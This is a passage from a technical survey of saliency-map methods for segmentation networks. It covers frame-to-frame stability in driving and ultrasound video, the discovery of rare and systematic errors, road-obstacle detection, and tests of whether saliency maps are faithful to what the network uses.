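| Drop when the building is covered | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The bicycle lost most of its influence, so it is probably the main cause of the label change. Contributions rarely add up this neatly in a real network, so the engineer should test this explanation by editing the frames. If the bicycle is responsible, covering it in the earlier frame should change the label to person, and pasting it from the earlier frame into the current one should bring back the label rider. Edits of the same size elsewhere would be a control.

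Software often rescales each saliency map so that its brightest point has a value of 1, which can spoil comparisons between frames. If the bicycle's value falls from 2.0 to 0.4 and the road's from 1.0 to 0.2, the rescaled maps are identical, even though both values have fallen by 80%.

Optical flow also tends to fail in the cases of most interest, such as occlusion. When a parked car hides a bicycle, the bicycle's pixels have no counterpart in the current frame, so their saliency can't be subtracted between frames. Adding up the saliency for each object and comparing the totals would avoid matching individual pixels.

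### Stable and unstable maps

Labels and maps can each be stable or unstable, and none of the four combinations has only one explanation:

| Labels | Maps | Possible explanation | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | The network uses similar evidence in both frames | That the label is right or the evidence is suitable |
| Stable | Unstable | The network has several sufficient clues and switches between them, or the saliency method is erratic | That the label is about to fail |
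| Unstable | Stable | Two classes are nearly tied, or the evidence changed without moving | That the evidence stayed the same |
| Unstable | Unstable | The network lost or gained evidence that matters | That this change caused the new label |

Video is least informative for finding errors when both the label and the saliency map stay stable across frames. For example, a network that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian because of the building behind her could produce the same wrong label and the same map for as long as the building stays in view.

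If the labels stay the same across frames but the saliency maps change, the image may contain duplicate evidence. For example, grid saliency might keep a bicycle's front wheel in one frame and its back wheel in the next. An unstable saliency method could produce the same result. Checking whether the maps stay stable under image noise is a separate test of the method.

When the predicted labels change between frames but the saliency maps stay the same, an engineer can check whether the logits for two classes are nearly tied. If they aren't, the highlighted region may look different from one frame to the next. For example, motion blur may have erased a wheel's spokes without moving the wheel.

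Cases where both the predicted label and the saliency map change between frames are the most promising for diagnosis, but blur or a change in exposure can disturb both. The loss of evidence from the map would then be a side effect of that change in the image, and restoring that evidence would not bring back the old label.

### Measures from heart ultrasound

The closest published measurements of saliency map stability in video segmentation come from medicine. In *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*, Noh and Chan (2026) studied networks that outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound videos. One was a U-Net that processed each frame separately. Five others used a ConvLSTM to combine five frames, spaced between 1 and 10 frames apart.

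For each sequence of five frames, they computed Grad-CAM maps and four measures. If Hₜ is the map of frame t and T is the number of frames, then

correlation = (1/(T−1)) Σ corr(Hₜ, Hₜ₊₁),

centroid motion = (1/(T−1)) Σ ‖cₜ₊₁ − cₜ‖,

where cₜ is the map's centre of mass, the average position of its pixels weighted by their saliency. Overlap with the mask is the share of the map's saliency that falls inside the ventricle's outline. Overlap between frames is the IoU of the most salient areas in successive maps, which Noh and Chan define by the top 20 per cent of saliency values. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) had earlier used similar measures of overlap and centroid motion, along with the proportion of frames in which a region stays highlighted.

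The ranges below cover all the frame spacings. The "bottleneck" is the part of the network where the feature grid is smallest.

| Source of the maps | Correlation | Centroid motion (pixels) | Overlap with mask | Overlap between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, final layer | 0.89–0.99 | 0.6–2.3 | 0.96 | 0.99–1.00 |
| ConvLSTM network, near the output | 0.92–1.00 | 0.4–1.7 | 0.68–0.91 | 0.73–0.91 |
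| ConvLSTM network, bottleneck after combining frames | 0.19–0.31 | 11.1–15.1 | 0.04–0.20 | 0.18–0.30 |
| ConvLSTM network, bottleneck before combining frames | 0.09–0.18 | 19.9–22.8 | 0.11–0.29 | 0.20–0.28 |

All six networks segmented the ventricle about equally well, with Dice scores between 0.910 and 0.917. The stability of the maps depended far more on the choice of layer than on the choice of network. Noh and Chan say they cannot tell whether the maps from the bottleneck vary because the features change over time or because the explanations are unstable.

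The two groups of maps also measure different things. The five bottleneck maps come from one run of the network and show what each input frame contributed to that run's prediction. The five maps near the output come from five runs, each centred on a different frame. Input frames may contribute unequally to one prediction, so some of the low correlation is expected.

The high correlations near the output are not strong evidence of good explanations either. In the U-Net, 96 per cent of the saliency lies inside the ventricle, so the maps may largely repeat the segmentation and be stable because the segmentation is stable. The study also didn't single out frames where the segmentation flickered, so it cannot show whether a change in the map explains a change in the label.

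### When the camera moves

The ventricle stays in roughly the same part of an ultrasound image, but nearly everything moves in a driving video. Suppose a saliency map's centroid moves from (600, 400) to (630, 404), while the centre of the cyclist moves from (610, 380) to (638, 383). The centroid moves about 30 pixels in the image, but about 2 relative to the cyclist. To correct for this motion when computing correlation and overlap between frames, an engineer would first shift the earlier map along the optical flow.

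Even with perfect alignment, a grid saliency map can jump between frames when the network's evidence hasn't changed, because the mask cells are fixed in the frame and an object such as a handlebar crosses from one cell to the next. Moving the grid with the object would reduce this artefact.

Mask overlap compares a saliency map with the object's mask in the same frame, so it doesn't require aligning frames. However, low overlap can mean something different in driving scenes than in the heart study. Saliency outside the ventricle looks like a fault, but saliency outside a cyclist's mask may be on the bicycle, which is legitimate evidence for "rider".

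Camera movement explains only some of the apparent flicker. In *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026), a study of drone video, 30.25 per cent of pixels changed label between sampled frames when the comparison ignored movement. After the researchers aligned the frames using measured depth and camera positions, 26.24 per cent still changed. The proportion in driving video would depend on speed and frame rate.

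Covering the bicycle in the current frame alone leaves it visible in the two earlier frames that spatio-temporal attention also uses. In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) move the covered area along the optical flow so that it hides the same object throughout a video. They tested this on networks that recognise human actions, not on segmentation. In a driving network, an engineer could cover the bicycle first in the current frame and then in all three. If the label changes only when all three are covered, the earlier frames were keeping it stable.

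## Evidence from rare objects and unusual scenes

Rare cases are harder than common ones, and they come in three kinds. A class may have few training examples, like the motorcycle class in Cityscapes. A familiar object may appear in an unusual setting, like a cow on a road. Or the network may have no class for the object, as when a network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes encounters a deer.

### What saliency can ask about a rare case

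An engineer can use saliency explanations to examine what evidence the network uses for a rare class and how it differs from the evidence for similar classes, but it is hard to find enough examples. In the Cityscapes audit by Hoyer and colleagues, the context statistics come from 323 frames for correctly labelled cars but only 8 for cars mislabelled as motorcycles. In these 8 frames, motorcycles supply 22 per cent of the salient context, compared with almost none for correctly labelled cars.

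A motorcycle beside the car might therefore be causing the error, but a single frame could produce this figure. Suppose seven frames have 100 units of saliency each, none of it on a motorcycle, and the eighth has 300 units, 220 of them on a motorcycle. Motorcycles' share of the total is then 220 / 1,000, or 22 per cent. With so few frames, an engineer would learn more by looking at each map than by adding them up.

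Context maps are well suited to checking whether an unusual setting changed the label of a familiar object, because the network has a score for the correct class that the engineer can compare with the score for the predicted class.

When an object belongs to none of the network's classes, there is no correct class score for a saliency map to explain. If the network labels a deer as a person or as road, a saliency map can show what supported that label, but someone has to notice the deer and the wrong label before the engineer can choose the target region.

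### The cow on the road

A network mistook a cow for a horse in an image from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with classes for both animals. When Hoyer and colleagues replaced the surroundings with a plain fill, the network labeled the cow correctly.

The network labelled the cow correctly against the plain fill, which contained no grass either. The animal's own pixels were therefore enough for "cow", and the original surroundings pushed the label towards "horse" through something other than the lack of grass. Repeating the test with other fills would rule out the possibility that this one happened to favour cows.

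The evidence that the map highlights the right part of the surroundings is weaker. Grid saliency looks for context that is enough to restore the horse score, but other parts of the scene might have the same effect. An engineer could check this by hiding only the highlighted part. If the label stayed "horse", the rest of the scene would also be enough to cause the error.

Hoyer and colleagues attribute the error to a bias in the training data, where horses are more likely than cows to appear on roads. Counting how often each animal appears on a road in the training images would test this.

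One photograph proves that context can override an animal's appearance in a segmentation network, but not how often this happens or how often a saliency map would identify the cause. To estimate those frequencies, researchers would need many photographs of cows on roads, including ones that the network labels correctly. They would also depend on the network. In another comparison on MS COCO, Hoyer and colleagues found that a network with a small encoder used the rails to segment a train, while one with a more powerful encoder did not.

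### Finding errors that recur

Reading saliency maps one at a time is a slow way to find out whether an error is part of a pattern. In *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024) automated the search for systematic errors, which are mistakes that a network makes repeatedly on the same kind of thing. Their method does not use saliency.

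The tests used two networks trained on BDD100k, one with a convolutional encoder and one with a transformer encoder. The framework looks for errors without needing true labels. It cuts out a rectangle around each region that the network labels as person or bicycle. A separate object detector, guided by the class name, then searches the rectangle for a person or a bicycle. If it finds none, the framework treats the region as an error.

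The framework next compares each error with its three most similar neighbours among the other errors. It measures similarity with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common form, and uses another model to write a caption for each patch. An error counts as systematic if

σ₁ + σ₂ − σ₃ ≥ 0.35,

where σ₁ is the average similarity between the patch's caption and the neighbouring images, σ₂ is its average similarity to the neighbours' captions, and σ₃ is its similarity to a phrase naming the predicted class.

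Suppose a patch labelled "person" has a caption about snow, and its neighbours also show snow. The three values might be 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, which gives 0.9. If the neighbours showed a wall, a lamp and a dog, the values might be 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0.15, and the framework would classify the error as random.

On 8,000 BDD100k images, both networks repeatedly labelled patches of snow and cars as people, and metal objects and car parts as bicycles. Some captions mentioned water where human evaluators saw reflections on car bonnets, so the automatic description of an error can be wrong.

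Singh and colleagues also ran the networks on ACDC, a set of 4,006 driving images that includes fog, snow, rain and darkness. The table gives the accuracy of the two steps in per cent, with ranges over both networks and two choices of detector:

| Images and predicted class | Deciding whether a patch is an error | Deciding whether an error is systematic |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100k, person | 65–70 | 83–95 |
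| BDD100k, bicycle | 65–75 | 68–81 |
| ACDC, person | 60–69 | 84–94 |
| ACDC, bicycle | 49–66 | 57–81 |

The first step is often wrong, though some of its apparent mistakes come from the grading. If the network outlines a real person too roughly, the grading counts the patch as an error even though the detector correctly finds a person there. Three human evaluators judged the second step and found no systematic errors in ACDC, so accuracy on ACDC measures only how well the framework rejects random errors.

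The framework can search thousands of images, which nobody could do by reading saliency maps, but it doesn't explain the errors it finds. It also discards everything outside the rectangle, so it can't show whether the network labelled a heap of snow as a person because of its shape or because it lay on a sidewalk. A sensible next step would be to compute context maps for a few of the snow patches.

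Singh and colleagues studied only false detections of people and bicycles. They did not look for people the network labelled as something else, an error that could be more dangerous. The method also relies on similar errors recurring. A lone deer labelled as a person would probably have no similar neighbours, so the framework would discard it.

### Clustering the heatmaps of failing images

Saliency maps can also do the grouping. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, start with test images that a network got wrong. Their tool, HUDD, applies relevance propagation to each image and records the relevance of every neuron in each internal layer. The idea is that failures with a common cause should have similar heatmaps. The distance between images a and b is

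d(a,b) = √( Σ (Hₐ(i,k) − H_b(i,k))² ), summed over locations i and channels k.

HUDD repeatedly merges the closest images into clusters. It does this separately for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and works out what they have in common. With five images per cluster, the workload would be:

| Task | Failing images | Clusters | Share to inspect (%) |
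|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5 |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4 |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8 |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4 |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3 |

*HUDD* (2022), a paper about the tool, reports a median share of 6.87 per cent. None of the six tasks is segmentation, and most involve faces.

The gaze results are still relevant to unknown objects because the network could choose among only eight directions, none of which was straight ahead. It gave images of eyes looking straight ahead several different wrong labels, but HUDD put them in one cluster, which pointed to the missing class. In the head-pose task, two clusters showed faces with visible teeth, which did not appear in the training images. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*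 (2022) also reports that HUDD exposed gaps in the training images and the set of classes.

HUDD can also find further failures by searching a pool of unlabelled images for ones whose heatmaps are close to an existing cluster. Engineers then label these images and retrain the network on them. For facial landmarks, this raised accuracy from 45.0 to 75.2 per cent, but retraining on images chosen without the clusters raised it to 73.8 per cent. Across all six tasks, HUDD's advantage over the best alternative was between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from having more training images.

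A later comparison suggests that heatmaps aren't the best way to group failures. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, tested 99 combinations of image features and clustering methods. They altered images that a network had classified correctly so that it would fail for a known reason, for example by adding blur, darkness or, on a car's back seat, a household object that was absent from the training data.

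A cluster's purity is the share of its images that have its most common planted cause. If 18 of 20 images show a face mask, the purity is 90 per cent. The best combination used features from a network pretrained on general photographs, with no heatmaps. The best methods had an average purity of 94.3 per cent and captured 96.7 per cent of the planted causes. They also worked well when a cause accounted for less than 10 per cent of the failing images. The six tasks included steering and locating cars, but again not segmentation.

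The planted causes may have favoured this approach because they visibly change the image. If a network mislabelled cyclists whenever a building was behind them, the cyclists and buildings could look quite different between frames, while the heatmaps showed the same reliance on the background. Heatmaps might group such failures better, but the comparison included no such case.

HUDD would also need changes to work on street scenes. Its distance compares heatmaps location by location, which makes sense for cropped faces, where the eyes are always in roughly the same place, but cyclists can appear anywhere in a frame. Suppose two heatmaps with four locations are [1, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 0, 1], and both mark a handlebar. Each is closer to an empty map (a distance of 1) than to the other (1.41). Adding up each channel's relevance over all locations before comparing would avoid this, but it would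 discard information about where the evidence was.

### Detecting objects without a class

Researchers now usually detect unknown obstacles from the segmentation network's own scores. Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, compared 11 existing methods and two of their own on video. One of the simplest ways to score a pixel is

obstacle score = 1 − the highest class score.

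A pixel whose highest class score is 0.95, for road, gets an obstacle score of 0.05, while a pixel whose highest class score is 0.40 gets an obstacle score of 0.60. The method works without a class for the obstacle or a person to notice it. However, it misses an unknown object that gets a high score for a familiar class, such as a deer that scores 0.95 for person.

Rai and colleagues used four datasets. SOS and Lost&Found come from Germany, LidarSOD from India, and AsRO from China. They built AsRO from an existing driving dataset, and it has 12,480 frames in 12 long videos, with obstacles such as traffic cones, dustbins and tricycles. These are the results for their stronger method, which adapts the video segmentation model SAM 2, in per cent:

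| Dataset | False positives when catching 95% of obstacle pixels | Average precision over all thresholds | Object-level F1 | Video consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | 3.69 | 79.24 | 28.14 | 43.27 |
| Lost&Found | 6.22 | 57.83 | 14.70 | 54.15 |
| LidarSOD | 25.56 | 14.00 | 3.25 | 40.48 |
| AsRO | 3.90 | 2.13 | 0.48 | 8.28 |

The first column gives the share of non-obstacle pixels that the method wrongly flags. The 3.90 per cent for AsRO is large compared with the share of pixels that obstacles cover, which is only about 0.02 per cent. In a million pixels, about 200 would belong to obstacles. The method would catch 190 of them and wrongly flag about 39,000 other pixels, so only about one flagged pixel in 200 would be part of an obstacle.

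The object-level F1 score combines the share of obstacles found with the share of detections that are correct, so a large obstacle doesn't outweigh a small one. Some methods that process each frame separately did better on this measure, and the best of them scored 46.67 per cent on Lost&Found.

Video consistency is the harmonic mean of two shares. The first is measured on pixels that belong to an obstacle throughout a clip, and is the share of them that the method flags in every frame. The second is measured on pixels that belong to the background throughout, and is the share of them that the method never flags. A method that flags everything therefore scores 100 per cent on obstacles but zero overall.

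Every method produced many false positives on the Indian roads, which differ from the German streets in the training data, and night scenes made this worse. An unfamiliar street can lower the network's confidence even when the street contains no unknown object.

### Finding failures or explaining them

None of these studies shows a saliency map alone revealing a new kind of rare failure. People recognised the cow, true labels identified HUDD's failing images, an object detector found the snow patches, and low class scores exposed the road obstacles. HUDD comes closest because its heatmaps can find more examples of a failure, but it needs some examples first.

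Saliency is more useful once engineers have a group of failures to explain. They could take a few of the snow patches, map the context that supports the label "person", and remove that context to see whether the label changes. For an obstacle the network confidently labels as road, they could check which surroundings support that label. The answer might help them choose new training images.

Engineers can also use maps of ordinary scenes to choose which rare cases to test. If a network relies heavily on bicycles to recognise riders, they could test it on people riding scooters or horses. They would still need the test to find out whether the network fails, because the map wouldn't show that.

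Hoyer and colleagues also propose using saliency to detect adversarial patches, patterns designed to fool a network. They argue that if most of the saliency lies outside an object, something may be misleading the network. They did not test this, and a simple rule based on it would also flag many correctly labelled riders, because the network relies on their bicycles to identify them.

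## Tests of whether saliency maps match what the network uses

How plausible a saliency map looks depends on what the viewer expects, so its plausibility is not evidence of what the network used. A map that highlights a cyclist's bicycle looks convincing because a person would also use the bicycle to tell a rider from a pedestrian. If the network relied on the road instead, a map that highlighted the road would be correct, even though it would look less convincing.

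Researchers still often judge saliency maps by eye. Hasany and colleagues, for example, checked Seg-XRes-CAM by visually comparing its maps with those of Seg-Grad-CAM and RISE. RISE measures how the network responds to masked images, so a resemblance to its maps is some evidence that Seg-XRes-CAM shows what the network uses, but the comparison is subjective and covers only a few images.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a saliency map's appearance can be misleading. They found that an edge detector's output on photographs looked strikingly similar to the saliency maps that some methods produced for an image classifier. An edge detector needs no network or training data, so its output cannot explain what a network learned.

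### Randomising the network's weights

Their main test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and compares the saliency maps before and after. If the maps hardly change, they don't depend on what the network learned, and an engineer can't use them to debug it. In one version, the researchers randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, until no learned weights were left. In another, they randomised a single layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others.

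They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on the shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. On new images this network could only guess, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. This fits the later X-ray experiments on unsuspected biases, in which guided backpropagation gave nearly the same maps for biased and normal networks.

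Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values changed almost immediately. The usual form of the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which can produce this effect. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 1 and 1:

| | Gradients | Gradients × pixel values | Absolute values |
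|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.5, −2, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Randomised network | 3, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The evidence has reversed sign between the two networks, but a map of absolute values is identical for both because it mostly repeats the image. Hoyer and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the multiplication by the input out of their version of integrated gradients.

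Later researchers found faults in the test itself. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the similarity index SSIM, which the 2018 study had used to compare maps. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.8 score 0.80, while two unrelated maps of random noise score about 0.005. A low similarity counts as a pass, so a method that produced nothing but noise would pass almost perfectly. Plain gradients tend to be noisy, which may explain some of their success.

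Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after layers are randomised. When they randomised all but the first 12 layers of an image classifier, maps from relevance propagation still highlighted the outline of a fish and ignored the surface of a lake. This makes sense, because if the intact early layers don't respond to a feature, no later layer can use it. In a network with skip connections, which carry signals past some layers, randomising one layer changed the class scores so little that a similar map was appropriate.

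In tests that covered the parts of the image each map marked as important, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients. The two kinds of test therefore rank the methods differently. However, the argument about intact early layers applies only while some learned weights remain, so it is a weaker defence of maps that hardly change even when every weight is random.

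The 2018 study and the reply both used image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same two tests to object detectors, whose task is closer to segmentation. For a segmentation network, an engineer would also have to keep the target region and class fixed, because a randomised network might label no pixels as rider. If the maps being compared were for different regions, almost any method would appear to pass.

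### Deleting and restoring the important pixels

Randomisation can show that a map does not depend on the network, but not that the map highlights the pixels the network uses. Deletion tests this more directly. The researcher removes pixels from most to least salient and records how the score changes. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

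The usual summary is the area under the curve of scores, or AUC. Suppose a researcher deletes a cyclist's surroundings in steps and records the average rider probability of the cyclist's pixels:

| Share deleted (%) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order of saliency | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| In random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

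Each AUC is the total area of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of the scores at its two ends. The lower AUC for the saliency order shows that it ranks influential pixels earlier than a random order would.

A score means little without such a control. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on 200 photographs of hand signs. Grad-CAM's deletion AUC was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random order, and its insertion AUC was 0.888, compared with 0.605. The paper presents this as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region.

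Random order is a weak baseline, though, because deleting scattered pixels leaves much of a hand visible. Grad-CAM tends to highlight a compact area, and almost any compact area over the hand might beat random order. *READ* (2026), a study of video classifiers, adds a control that ranks the centre of the image highest. Tests on street scenes would need a similar control, because a map that always highlighted the lower middle of the frame would cover a lot of road and traffic.

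*READ* summarises each ranking as the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC. It also points out that deleting the least important regions first gives no new information when insertion uses the same ranking and filler, because deleting the bottom 75 per cent, for example, leaves the same image as inserting the top 25 per cent. Deleting the most important regions first leaves different images, so its result can contradict that of the insertion test.

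Duplicate evidence, such as the two wheels of a bicycle, is one cause of such contradictions. A map that highlights only one wheel could do well on insertion and badly on deletion. Insertion measures whether the highlighted pixels are sufficient and deletion measures whether they are necessary, and an engineer may need to know both.

### Images unlike any in training

A deletion test runs the network on unnatural images, so some of the drop in score may come from the filler that replaces the deleted pixels, as with occlusion maps. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) add in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that a blanked patch can still affect the output through its shape and location. For example, blanking out exactly the pixels of a bicycle under a cyclist leaves a hole that still looks something like a bicycle.

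Researchers have tried to make the deleted area less conspicuous. Binder and colleagues filled it with a blurred copy of the image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports one test with average colours and another with ROAD, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. These fillers avoid a hard edge but still leave something unusual in the image, such as an asphalt-coloured patch where a bicycle should be.

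Zhu et al. (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, went further and filled the gaps with a diffusion model, which generates realistic image content. Their test gave significantly different judgements from earlier ones, which they consider less reliable, so a method's measured faithfulness depends partly on the filler. However, if the image shows a person in a riding posture, the diffusion model may paint the missing bicycle back in. The rider score would then hardly fall, and the test would wrongly penalise a map that had highlighted the bicycle.

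Rao and colleagues avoided fillers. They arranged four photographs in a grid and processed each separately, giving each its own classifying layer. The score for the top-left photograph therefore could not depend on the other three, and any saliency on those three had to be wrong. They put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears. In one grid, Grad-CAM highlighted a butterfly that could not have influenced the score.

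Rao and colleagues also found that some of the differences between methods came from the layers at which researchers usually apply them. Grad-CAM typically explains only the last part of a network, while pixel gradients explain all of it, which is harder. When they compared methods at the same layer, some of the apparent differences nearly vanished.

These experiments used image classifiers, but a segmentation version seems possible. Researchers could have the network process the two halves of a street scene separately and then explain a region in the left half, so any saliency in the right half would be false. This would test whether a method highlights pixels the network did not use, but not whether it finds the context a normal network uses, because separating the halves removes much of that context.

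### Disturbing the image slightly

Stability tests compare saliency maps before and after a small change to the image, such as faint noise or a slight shift in brightness. If the network's behaviour is unchanged, a large change in the map suggests that the saliency method is erratic. The comparison should leave out images whose prediction changes, since a new label may require a new explanation. For segmentation, this involves checking the labels inside the target region and keeping its outline fixed.

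The network can predict the same labels from different evidence, though, and a faithful map should change when the evidence does. A map can also be stable without being faithful. For example, a map that always showed a bright square in the middle of the frame would be perfectly stable, whatever the network used.

Ordinary noise is also a milder test than a deliberate attack. Gipiškis (2025) showed in *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation* that explanations of segmentation can be manipulated.

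### A benchmark for segmentation

In March 2026, Sakib and colleagues published a benchmark that combined several of these tests for segmentation. They applied it to three networks, DeepLabV3, FCN and LRASPP, using two datasets. Pascal VOC is a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, and SBD provides object outlines for a larger set of Pascal photographs. Neither is a driving dataset, though the classes include cars, bicycles and people.

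They compared four ways of making saliency maps: class activation maps with averaged gradients, element-wise gradient maps, region masking (occlusion with a fixed grid), and their own combination of the last two.

Two of the measures depend on where the deleted pixels are. If S is the score of the target region, x the original image, x_in the image after deletion of important pixels inside the region, and x_out the image after deletion outside it, then as plain differences the measures are

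target drop = S(x) − S(x_in),

off-target drop = |S(x) − S(x_out)|.

Suppose the score is 0.90 in the original image. Deleting pixels inside the region lowers it to 0.50, and deleting pixels outside lowers it to 0.80, so the target drop is 0.40 and the off-target drop is 0.10. In the benchmark, a large target drop counts as a sign of faithfulness. A large off-target drop counts as a sign of leakage, which means the map assigns importance to pixels outside the region it should explain.

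The tests showed a trade-off between faithfulness, speed and stability that judging the maps by eye would not have revealed. Region masking was the most faithful method by the deletion measure. Element-wise gradients were the fastest and most stable, but less faithful. The combined maps did better on deletion than either type of gradient map and were still fairly stable, but they needed the extra network runs that masking requires.

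Region masking had an advantage in the deletion test because its maps are built and tested in much the same way. A map that correctly predicts the effects of grey patches will score well even if the network is reacting to the grey itself rather than to the loss of what it covers. Repeating the comparison with one filler for building the maps and another for testing them would show how much this affects the results.

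On insertion, the order was almost reversed. The table gives the average gain and the standard deviation between runs, with higher gains being better:

| Method | SBD (11 runs) | Pascal VOC (6 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients | 0.281 ± 0.196 | 0.123 ± 0.094 |
| Element-wise gradients | 0.226 ± 0.199 | 0.060 ± 0.009 |
| Region masking | 0.097 ± 0.037 | 0.031 ± 0.013 |
| Combined | 0.114 ± 0.047 | 0.074 ± 0.017 |

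Sakib and colleagues explain that broad maps tend to do well on insertion, even when they are less selective, because they restore a recognisable piece of the scene early on. Which method looks most faithful therefore depends largely on the test, and in this benchmark "most faithful" means most faithful under deletion. The spread on SBD is also too large for the order of the two gradient methods there to mean much.

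The off-target results depended heavily on the network. For element-wise gradients on Pascal VOC, the drop averaged 0.982 across the three networks, but was about 2.565 for DeepLabV3, 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. The DeepLabV3 result was similar with both random seeds, so a single unusual run doesn't explain it. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so these figures must be on another scale and can't be compared directly with the worked example. The differences between networks still show that an engineer can't assume a method will behave the same way on a new one.

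In the benchmark's failure cases, saliency maps often covered too little of thin structures and sometimes highlighted strongly textured objects near the target. These failures would matter in traffic, since street scenes contain many poles, railings and bicycle wheels.

### Leakage or evidence from context

The benchmark counts importance outside the object as leakage, which conflicts with using saliency to find context bias. Suppose a network labels a pedestrian as a rider because of a bicycle parked beside her. A faithful map should highlight that bicycle, which lies outside the target region. If deleting it lowers the rider score from 0.90 to 0.30, the benchmark would count the off-target drop of 0.60 against the map, even though the drop is good evidence that the network used the bicycle.

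The measure can also miss real leakage. If a map wrongly highlights a distant tree that the network ignores, deleting the tree leaves the score at 0.90 and the off-target drop is zero. The off-target drop measures how much the network depends on the highlighted surroundings, so the name "leakage" fits only if the network should ignore them.

In the worked example, the score could have fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 because the network lost useful context or because the filler disrupted its prediction. To tell which, an engineer could delete an equal area of surroundings that the map does not highlight, in pieces of similar shape and at similar distances from the object. If the score then falls only to 0.89, the highlighted context probably matters. If it falls to 0.80 again, the highlighted context matters no more than the other surroundings.

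Scores based on an object's outline can also be misleading as tests of faithfulness. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani, 2025) measures how much of an object's mask a map covers and how much of the map falls outside the mask. This suits the paper's purpose of turning saliency maps into segmentation masks, where any area outside the object is an error. It would be misleading as a test of faithfulness because, as Rao and colleagues note, scoring a map against an object's box assumes that the network uses only what is inside the box.

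The digit experiment used the opposite standard and rated maps higher for highlighting the planted texture. This was possible only because the researchers knew that the networks relied on that texture. In a real street scene, the amount of saliency outside an object doesn't show whether a map is good. Testing the map requires checking whether changing the highlighted context affects the label more than changing other context does. The background check for L-CRP on Cityscapes was similar, but it measured changes in relevance rather than in the predictions.

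### Four methods on street images

In *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision*, Mastroianni and Sager-Müller (2024) compared saliency methods on real street images from the Zurich scenes in Cityscapes. Their networks, DeepLabV3 and FCN, were trained on everyday photographs, not driving data. On 122 images, DeepLabV3 reached an IoU of 0.633 for cars but only 0.232 for people and 0.052 for bicycles, so they examined saliency maps only for cars and people.

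The methods were Grad-CAM, plain gradients, feature ablation and LIME. Feature ablation is a form of occlusion. LIME hides different combinations of regions and estimates from the results how much each one matters. The researchers reduced the images to 512 by 256 pixels to save time. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for cars and the second for people:

| Method | Run time (seconds) | Sensitivity to brightness (lower is better) | Highlighted pixels inside the object (higher is better) | Highlighted pixels outside the object (lower is better) | Concentration of the map (higher is better) |
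|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 0.043 / 0.022 | 0.472 / 0.287 | 0.026 / 0.096 | 0.302 / 0.242 |
| Plain gradients | 18 | 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.001 / 0.003 | 0.125 / 0.167 | 0.793 / 0.722 |
| Feature ablation | 117 | 0.199 / 0.351 | 0.929 / 0.640 | 0.079 / 0.334 | 0.258 / 0.159 |
| LIME | 144 | 0.194 / 0.389 | 0.929 / 0.640 | 0.079 / 0.334 | 0.327 / 0.128 |

These columns show efficiency, robustness, localisation (two columns) and complexity. Even the fastest method took far longer than the interval between two video frames. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller say they chose one street scene for the maps but don't say how many images the scores are based on, so small differences between scores should carry little weight.

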